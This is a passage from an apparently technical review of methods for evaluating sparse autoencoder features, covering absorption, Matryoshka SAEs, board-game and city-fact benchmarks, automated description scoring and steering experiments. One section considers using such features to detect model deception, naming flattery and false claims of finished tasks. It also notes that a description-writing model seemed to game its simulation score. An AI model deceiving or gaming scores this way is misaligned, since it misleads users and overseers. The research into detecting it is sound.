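Consider again a token with activations **p** + **c**, where **p** is "starts with S" and **c** is "short". Suppose the general feature is among the first 2,048 and the narrow one is in the last group. The four smaller dictionaries then contain only the general feature. If it fires, each of them leaves out **c** and has an error of 1. If absorption stops it from firing, each leaves out the whole vector and has an error of 2. The full dictionary rebuilds the token exactly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss on this token, while reducing the number of active features by one. This penalty on absorption depends on the two features being in different groups. If they are in the same group, every dictionary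 that has the general feature also has the narrow one, and absorption adds no error.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with a known hierarchy of 20 concepts. An ordinary SAE's general features stopped firing whenever a narrower feature was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's general features mostly kept firing. They then used a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had a general feature that covered both names.

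The largest test compared a Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE on the first-letter task, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that lets the number of active features vary from token to token around a fixed average. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

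The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. At a higher L0, the model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstruction. Automated interpretability scores were also about the same, so in this case fewer missed instances didn't make the features harder to describe. Bussmann and colleagues also ablated the features most specific to one class of text and checked how much this hurt classifiers for that class and for others. The Matryoshka SAE confined the effect to the intended class better than any of six other designs.

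Changing the number of nested dictionaries involved a trade-off. With ten instead of five, absorption fell slightly further, but automated interpretability scores fell and the model's predictions from the reconstruction got worse. With three, predictions improved but absorption increased. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss had a similar effect to using fewer of them.

Other faults remain despite these gains. The tests measured absorption only on letters and didn't measure hedging, which small inner dictionaries make worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that a second training run, or a run at another L0, will find the same useful features.

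### Many narrow features for one concept

Board games offer hundreds of concepts to test, compared with 26 in the first-letter test. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses chess and Othello to study how completely an SAE covers what a model represents. It examines two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier studies had found that probes could read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations.

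The list of concepts consisted of every piece on every square. Chess has twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares, which makes 768 concepts, and Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes each concept in turn, finds the single feature with the highest F1 score for it, and averages these scores.
- **Board reconstruction** uses features in combination. It first finds every feature that has at least 95% specificity for some concept in 1,000 games. In 1,000 other games, it predicts that a concept is present whenever any of its features is active, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board.

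The best scores for each method were as follows, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that many features were specific but not sensitive. Suppose ten features each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and nowhere else. Each has an F1 score of only 0.18, so coverage of this concept is poor, but together they detect the knight every time. A team that wants to know whether a piece is on a square could use such a group if it had labels to find the features, but it would miss most instances if it used only the single best one.

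SAEs with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096, although the two looked equally good on L0 and on how well the model predicted moves from the reconstruction. This is consistent with the finding that wide SAEs absorb more, because coverage and reconstruction scores also rise when a dictionary has features for more concepts. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage in the chess model and did somewhat worse at an L0 above 150. They suggest that such an L0 is too high for a model with only 512 numbers in each activation vector.

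Both scores depend on the list of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found a feature that fired when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. This is a sensible chess concept, but it gets no credit when the list contains only pieces and squares. They therefore made a second list of strategic concepts, but chose its entries themselves. Neither score involves an intervention, so the results don't show whether the models use these features to choose moves.

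### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested causal connection on a task that researchers had already analysed in detail. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which the names first appear.

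Knowing these facts, Makelov and colleagues could build a dictionary without training an SAE. The feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. The sum of three such features approximates the activations on any sentence p:

$$\mathbf{a}(p) \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{recipient}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{giver}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{order}}$$

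To change the recipient from Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's. Three tests used the supervised dictionary of these vectors as a benchmark for SAEs.

Makelov and colleagues first tested whether the reconstruction was sufficient for the task. They replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. They also tested whether the reconstruction was necessary, by removing it and checking whether the model could still do the task using only the part the SAE had failed to rebuild. Plain SAEs did well on both tests when trained on sentences of this type, but not when trained on general web text.

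In the second test, Makelov and colleagues edited one fact by removing one SAE feature and adding another. An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did with activations from a real sentence with the new name. An SAE could score well without representing the facts separately if it had one feature for each combination of names and order, because swapping that feature would overwrite all three facts at once. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Plain SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, even though their reconstructions were sufficient for the task. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

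The third test checked whether features had a clear interpretation, using their F1 scores for facts such as "the recipient is Mary". Many features scored above 0.8. But when Makelov and colleagues chose features for editing by this score, the edits worked less well than when they chose the features that brought the activations closest to the target. So a feature that detects a name well is not always the best one for changing it.

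The good results for TopK SAEs came under favourable conditions. Makelov and colleagues trained them on sentences from the task and set the number of active features to three, the same number as in the supervised dictionary. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know that number. The choice of facts also mattered. Other ways of describing the sentences did no better in the tests, and some sets of facts approximate the activations poorly.

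The three facts in these sentences vary independently, whereas facts about a city are often related. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an intervention could separate related facts like these in Meta's Llama2-7B. The dataset gives the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities. It also covers four other types of entity, such as Nobel laureates and occupations.

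To test a feature for "country", Huang and colleagues run the model on a text about Paris but set the feature to the value it has on a text about Tokyo. Asked for the country of Paris, the model should now answer "Japan". Asked what people in Paris speak, it should still answer "French", and it should still place Paris in Europe. They call the share of answers that change as intended Cause, and the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same Iso:

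$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

A score near 0.5 means little, because very different failures can produce it. An intervention that does nothing has an Iso of 1 and a Cause of 0, while one that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's has an Iso of 0 and a Cause of 1, so both score 0.5. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, reuses the questions about country, continent and language. Half of its prompts are about the attribute that the intervention should change, which balances the two kinds of failure in the same way.

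Huang and colleagues compared SAEs with several methods that learn from labelled examples. Their own method, Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search, was the most effective. They designed it to find directions that meet several causal requirements at once, which gave it an advantage over the SAE, which was trained without interventions. The SAE also rebuilt the activations imperfectly, which can change the model's answer even if the SAE's features are right. The SAE they tested was a plain one with 16,384 features, and Makelov and colleagues' results suggest that a newer design might have done better.

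A low score may also be due to the model rather than the feature. Every city in Japan is in Asia, so a model might compute the continent from the country. Changing the country would then change the continent too, even if the country feature were perfect. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable, and regard evidence of this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

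### Training with labels

Methods that used labels did well in all of these tests. Probes beat single SAE features at spelling and at reading the chessboard, and the supervised dictionary was hard to match at editing names. An obvious next step is to train the SAE itself with labels, as Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*. Their guided SAE ties some features to labelled concepts during training and leaves the others to represent whatever helps reconstruction.

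They also introduced a Feature Monosemanticity Score, which measures how far a concept is confined to its own feature. According to *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), the score compares how well features classify a concept before and after some of them are removed or added. If one feature holds the whole concept, classification should fail without that feature and improve little when others are added. Absorption would lower such a score, because narrower features would hold part of the concept.

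Härle and colleagues tested the guided SAE on detecting toxic text, identifying writing style and recognising people's private attributes. They report that it had higher monosemanticity than existing SAEs, and that steering with it was more effective and damaged the text's quality less. It makes sense that detection and steering improved together, because training with labels favours keeping a general feature active on instances that a narrower feature would otherwise absorb.

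The score is weaker evidence than the steering results. It depends on concept labels, which the guided SAE had in training and ordinary SAEs did not, so we should expect the guided SAE to score higher. Labels also help only with concepts that somebody has thought of and can recognise in text. They don't make the dictionary more complete, and a guided SAE can't be relied on to find a dangerous behaviour that nobody has described. For a known concept, a team with enough labels could also train a probe, which is simpler. The guided SAE is more useful if the team also wants to steer, or to examine what else is active alongside the concept.

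### Whether the results carry over to abstract concepts

Chanin and colleagues argue that missed instances matter most for behaviours such as bias and deception, where users need to be confident that a feature tracks the whole behaviour. None of these experiments tested deception, but absorption could occur there too, because it can affect any general concept with narrower forms. Deception plausibly has such forms, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task.

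How often this would happen is much less certain. First letters may be an extreme case, because every English word has one and thousands of words can serve as narrower concepts that never occur without their letter. An abstract concept may be rarer and have fewer narrow forms with their own features. The results for the letter Z suggest that the best L0 depends on how rare a concept is, so a team can't just copy the settings that worked for the average letter.

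Errors are also harder to count when people disagree about the concept. Anyone can check whether "short" begins with S, but whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the model represented as true and, on many definitions, on what it intended. Suppose annotators mark 100 answers as deceptive, but 40 of these are honest mistakes, and a feature fires on exactly the other 60. Its measured sensitivity is 60%, although it fired on every answer that was actually deceptive. A probe trained on the same labels would learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes and would therefore appear to be the better detector.

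The interventions would also need to change, because most of these tests check one predicted word, such as a letter, a name or a country. Deception can extend over a whole conversation, and an intervention that removes one false statement may leave the plan behind it intact. Härle and colleagues' work on toxicity is closer to a test of deception, but toxicity is usually visible in the text, whereas a successful lie looks like an honest answer.

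The controlled tests are therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If an SAE misses words beginning with S, a team has reason to check its deception feature for the same fault. Passing the spelling test is much weaker evidence about the deception feature, because the labels, the frequency of the concept and the way the model uses it may all differ.

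## Ratings of feature descriptions by people and language models

For most features, a simple check, such as looking at a word's spelling, can't show whether the concept is present. Someone has to write down what the feature seems to respond to and then judge whether each text fits that description. A dictionary can hold millions of features, so language models now do most of the writing and judging, and people check a sample.

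### The automated interpretability pipeline

Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large body of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each feature is active.
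2. Show a language model 40 excerpts that activate one feature. Each is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The language model writes a short description.
3. Give the description to a second language model, together with new excerpts, and have it predict where the feature is active.
4. Compute how well the predictions match the real activations.

In the original form of step 3, called simulation, the second model predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$, where bars mark averages over the tokens:

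$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

An SAE feature is off on almost every token, so the main difficulty is predicting whether it fires, not how strongly. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that are cheaper than simulation and have yes-or-no answers. In detection, a model given the feature's description says whether an excerpt activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the model says whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The researchers estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

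When they compared ways of writing descriptions, they used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature. With equal numbers, accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating excerpts accepted} + \text{share of non-activating excerpts rejected})$$

If the second model judges correctly, the first share is the feature's specificity for the described concept. The second share does not measure the feature's sensitivity, because when a concept is rare, nearly all non-activating excerpts lack it even if the feature misses half of the concept's instances.

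### How the choice of test texts changes the score

Evaluators have often tested descriptions on a mixture of the strongest activations and random text. This tends to raise the score, because features are usually most specific when they fire strongly. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on the strongest excerpts with descriptions based on the whole range of activation strengths. Those based on the strongest excerpts were shorter and better at ruling out non-activating text, but they missed many of the weaker activations, which a test using only the strongest excerpts would not have detected. Descriptions based on the whole range had better coverage, though some were too broad to be meaningful.

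Random text also makes it easy for a description to be too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an earlier paper by the lead researcher of *RAVEL*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The usual test set had five texts with strong activations and five random ones. If a share n of all texts contains "2001", the chance that the random texts reveal the mistake is

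$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If "2001" appears in one text in a thousand, this is about 0.5%. The description would nearly always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to half of what the description covers.

Non-activating excerpts that resemble the activating ones are a much harder test of a description than random text. Suppose a feature fires only on code in the programming language Dart, and its description is "programming code". If 5% of the non-activating excerpts are code, the description matches all the activating excerpts and only 5% of the others, so its accuracy is 97.5%. If all the non-activating excerpts are code in other languages, the description matches those too, and its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

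*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test. In one, a language model wrote five texts that should activate the feature and five unrelated to the description. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation, which is an easy standard to meet. In the other test, people read a description and chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar one that didn't activate it at all.

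Some evaluations deliberately leave out borderline texts. Puri and colleagues have a language model rate whether each text clearly expresses the concept, partly expresses it or doesn't express it, and they discard the middle group before scoring. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes writing descriptions in a structured language, follows the same procedure. Discarding borderline texts reduces the noise from uncertain ratings, but an alarm in real use would also have to handle them.

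### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

In May 2024, a few months before Paulo and colleagues' work, Templeton and colleagues had relied mainly on Claude 3 Opus's ratings of the texts that activate a feature. The full scale was:

| Rating | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole text |
| 1 | Related to the text but not near the marked token, or only vaguely related |
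| 2 | Loosely related to the marked token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

The ratings covered features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. All four matched their descriptions less well when they fired weakly. The bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

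Templeton and colleagues listed several possible reasons. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence, or it might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE might separate concepts poorly, interference might activate features by accident, or the descriptions might be slightly wrong. The ratings can't distinguish between these causes. The team had found earlier that setting weak activations to zero could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

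The four features were chosen because they were easy to interpret. Claude 3 Opus also described a fairer sample of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and predicted their activations on new text. The features scored higher on average, and a random sample of features also scored higher than neurons on the 0 to 3 scale.

The scale covers only texts on which a feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias and a feature may stand for something narrower than its activating texts suggest. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on every sentence, which shows that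 it doesn't depend on the English name. But each of these few sentences was entirely about the bridge, so the check gives little evidence of how often the feature misses a passing mention.

The steering experiments also tested the descriptions. The team had based the descriptions only on activating texts, then steered the model on prompts where the features were off. The descriptions could easily have failed to predict the effects, but they predicted them correctly in the published examples. Steering with the bridge feature made the model call itself the bridge, and steering with the transit feature at five times its maximum activation made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

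Setting the code-error feature to minus five times its maximum made the model miss a bug, and setting it to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for a correct program that added two numbers. Setting a feature for addition to five times its maximum made the model give 3, their sum, as the result of a function that multiplied 1 and 2.

These results come from a few hand-picked features on a few prompts, at strengths well above any the features reach on their own. They are good evidence that adding a feature can be enough to produce the behaviour in its description, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that feature for the behaviour. Templeton and colleagues also suspected that many other features represented other kinds of code error, so the question of breadth remained open.

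### When the description is wrong

A low score can come from a bad description of a good feature. Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in having years of experience under one's belt. An automated pipeline had described it as "belt". The texts that activated the feature contained the word, so the description looked accurate on them. But new texts about belts, written by a language model, didn't reliably activate the feature.

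If a feature responds to every use of the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as responding to any mention of a belt, and one mention in twenty is part of the expression, its sensitivity will appear to be only 5%. A description that is too narrow makes the feature seem unspecific. If the description were "work experience under someone's belt", the feature's response to "a few drinks under his belt" would count as a false alarm.

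Rewriting a feature's description and scoring it again can help show whether the description or the feature is at fault. Puri and colleagues did this for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many of the existing descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity, and purity was even lower among the 10% with the highest simulation scores. New descriptions raised purity considerably and reduced clarity slightly, so the old descriptions were partly responsible for the low purity. The researchers think this was because the model that produced the old descriptions had learned to maximise the simulation score. Rewriting doesn't always help. Another feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and no short description would fit all of them.

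In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed how unreliable highly rated descriptions could be. They sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description.

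On average, 64% of the strings that fitted the description activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the description. In the terms used here, the first figure is sensitivity and the second is specificity. Huang and colleagues call them precision and recall, because they judge the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", and also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. The simulation score barely correlated with how well a description did in this test (−0.1), though a correlation is hard to detect when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

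They then tested whether the model used the neurons that the descriptions identified, with the kind of swap that *RAVEL* later applied to cities. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their values on "The year after 2023 is" with their values from "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from "2024" to "2001". Similar tasks covered other numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, swapping the neurons whose descriptions scored best for the relevant concept had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen ones. Swapping neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant tokens had far more effect, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions mostly failed to identify them.

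Neurons are often polysemantic, so these numbers don't carry over to SAE features, but the complaint about vague wording still applies. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Two judges who read the phrase differently will give the same feature different scores. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language with fixed rules of interpretation, and the structured language in *Semantic Regexes* is one attempt at this. Descriptions in such a language are easier to check, but it may have no way to express a concept like sarcasm.

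### Training a model to write better descriptions

He and colleagues make rewriting and rescoring part of training. Their explainer is a language model that receives a feature's direction and writes a description. They first train it to imitate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. It then writes six candidate descriptions for each of several thousand features. A second model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces. They then train the explainer to favor the best candidate over a plausible one that scored lower, and they run this stage twice.

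The table below compares its descriptions with Neuronpedia's default ones and with those from two stronger models. The first column gives the share of newly written texts that activated the feature to at least half its recorded maximum, for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The second gives the average number of correct answers from three people who each saw 50 features in the test with similar texts. Guessing would average 25 correct answers.

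| Source of the description | Texts that activated the feature | Correct choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 33.9% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 43.7 |

Every row used the same features, so the low default score was largely due to the descriptions. Most of the improvement in the first column came from using a stronger model, and the special training added a little more. That column measures something close to what the training rewarded, although He and colleagues used new features and different prompts for the evaluation. The human test is more independent, but it is small.

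The default description of one feature was about coding syntax and web development, and a text based on it didn't activate the feature. The explainer identified the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text based on that description activated the feature more strongly than the recorded maximum. GPT-5 described another feature as responding to present-tense verbs ending in "-s", but the feature responded to "Hates" in film titles.

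This training can also make descriptions too narrow. A candidate scores highly if just one of its four texts activates the feature strongly, so a description can do well by naming one reliable trigger and leaving out everything else. For example, "division by zero in Python" might score very well for a feature that responds to all kinds of code error. He and colleagues found signs of this when they increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten. More of the texts written from the final descriptions activated the features, but a judge became worse at using the descriptions to recognise the effects of steering. The researchers conclude that optimising for the strongest activation narrows the meaning of a description.

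### Scoring features without describing them

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid description errors by not using descriptions. In their intruder test, a judge sees five short excerpts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that activates other features instead. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Under this test, a feature counts as interpretable if people can recognise the pattern in its activating texts, even if they have no short phrase for it.

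The researchers did the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs of SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall, and 78% when the four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but remained above chance even in the weakest tenth.

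Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. In the earlier study by Paulo and colleagues, people rated how well descriptions fitted texts for 81 features. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, simulation scores 0.60 and detection scores 0.59. The comparison somewhat favours the intruder test, because people and the language model did exactly the same task in that test.

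A judge can also check, without a description, whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. Paulo and Belrose showed Llama 3.1 70B five excerpts that activated the same feature, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another, and asked it to find the odd one out. If the feature stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, the model should not be able to do this. With four excerpts from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, it succeeded 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often differ from strong ones in content, as the Claude 3 Sonnet ratings had suggested. But when most of the excerpts were weak, the model did no better than chance, perhaps because the weak excerpts had too little in common for a strong one to stand out.

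The intruder test is stricter than a description-based score with a feature that has two meanings, which the score can accept if the description names both. If the two topics are equally common, half of all draws contain three excerpts on one topic and one on the other. The judge then sees two odd excerpts and may choose the wrong one. But the test can also be lenient, because the intruder usually comes from unrelated text. A feature for Dart could pass even if the judge took it for a feature for code in general. Because all the other excerpts activate the feature, the test doesn't measure how many instances of its topic the feature misses.

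### Whether the scores favour narrow features

A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe and predict. A dictionary might therefore get a high average score only because it contains many such features, and choosing SAEs by this score would favour narrow features over broad ones.

The design of the tests partly supports this concern. Simulation and fuzzing both reward knowing exactly which token activates a feature, which is easy for a word and hard for a theme. The excerpts are only 32 tokens long, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer passages. Even a feature that reliably detected a lie developing over a conversation would be at a disadvantage. Paulo and colleagues also found that SAEs with more features had higher scores. This is consistent with the scores favouring narrow features, since features tend to get narrower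 as a dictionary grows, but SAEs with more features might also separate concepts better.

Puri and colleagues claim that simulation tends to favour broad, high-level descriptions. This does not contradict the earlier claim, which is about features rather than descriptions. When the comparison is random text, an overly broad description scores almost as well as a precise one, as the "2000 and 2001" example shows. A broad feature has no such advantage, because the judge still has to predict where it fires.

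Some results count against a strong bias towards narrow features. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones, although their general features fire on more instances. Paulo and colleagues found lower scores in a model's earliest layers. Early layers usually represent more concrete concepts, so they would be expected to score higher if simple features had a large advantage. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scope, which would require comparing narrow and broad features with the same specificity and sensitivity.

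The size of the bias probably depends on the test. Detection doesn't require the judge to find the exact token, so it should be fairer to features that respond to a theme. Paulo and colleagues recommend using detection together with fuzzing, because a description can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection if it names a common token without the context in which that token activates the feature.

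## Experiments that change a feature and measure the effect

Researchers test a feature's causal connection by changing its activation and running the rest of the model. Ablation and steering change the activation in different ways, and their results support different conclusions.

### Ablation

Suppose a model is processing a text c, and **x** is its activation vector at one token. The SAE computes the feature activations and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Ablating feature j subtracts its contribution, $f_j\mathbf{d}_j$, from the reconstruction. Researchers then run the remaining layers twice, once from the full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without feature j, and subtract the resulting logits:

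$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j\mathbf{d}_j) - \phi_c(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $\phi_c$ stands for the rest of the model, which produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Ablating a feature lowers the logits of tokens it had been supporting and raises the logits of tokens it had been suppressing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's effect by these changes in the logits.

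The baseline is the SAE's own reconstruction because the SAE never rebuilds **x** exactly. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10.0 with the original activations, 9.2 with the reconstruction, and 9.0 with the reconstruction minus the feature. Removing the feature therefore lowers the logit by 0.2. Comparing that last result with the original model would give a drop of 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from reconstruction error.

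Researchers can also add the error, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, back after the ablation and compare the result, $\mathbf{x} - f_j\mathbf{d}_j$, with $\mathbf{x}$. Again the two runs differ only in the feature. The two methods can give different results because the later layers are nonlinear and start from different activations.

A large ablation effect is evidence that the model was using the feature on that text. A small effect is harder to interpret because other features may carry the same information. Ablating several features together can help check this. Ablation changes nothing where a feature is already off, so it can't show what the feature would do if it were active there.

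### Steering

Steering replaces $f_j$ with a chosen value α. With the reconstruction error added back, the activations become

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Clamping sets a feature's activation to a chosen value, α. On a token where the feature is off, this adds α times the feature's direction to the model's activations. Ablation is the special case where α is zero. Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen use clamping in *Steering LLMs?*, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude 3 Sonnet.

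Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead add to the feature's current activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + s\,a_{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the activation of the most active feature on the prompt, and $s$ is the steering factor. With $s = 2$, steering increases the chosen feature's activation by $2a_{\max}$.

Steering with an inactive feature shows how its direction can change the output, but not what the model normally uses the feature for. Steering with a feature that the model does use can also have no clear effect. For example, if a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, ablating it may stop the copying, but adding it to a prompt with nothing to copy won't make any particular word more likely.

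### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues investigated which features are worth steering with. They began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a feature's direction, skipping the layers in between. This gives every token a score, and they took the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the set L that the feature should promote.

Their input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens, T, that are also in L:

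$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they steer with a factor of 10 on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They find the token in L that the model now ranks highest, and combine its rank r and probability p:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The score approaches 1 when steering makes the model almost certain to produce one of the 20 tokens.

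One feature in layer 8 responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate steering did not introduce the concept into the model's text, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens were forms of "hair", and at the best steering strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

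Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and these were not ideal for steering. One had "contact" as its top token, but steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

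The input score doesn't measure interpretability, so this result doesn't show a conflict between interpretability and causal connection. A feature that fires on "Eiffel" and promotes "Tower" would be easy to describe and have a predictable effect, yet its input score could be 0. The result shows only that few features both respond to certain tokens and strongly promote the same ones. A 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues provides more direct evidence. According to Arad and colleagues, it found a weak negative correlation, on average, between a feature's causal role and the score of a description based on the texts that activate it.

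To test whether the output score identifies good features for steering, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 neutral prompts by up to 20 tokens. The continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from L when features were not selected, and 1.1 to 1.4 when only features with an output score of at least 0.9 were used. Removing the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement. Some of the gain came from choosing later layers, where unselected features averaged about 0.8. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the 20 tokens in L.

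### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, judges the steered text by its content. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while a steering method tries to make it include a given concept, such as baseball. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and is fluent (q). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

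$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{q}}$$

The harmonic mean is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball". Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 have the same ordinary average but a harmonic mean of 1.2.

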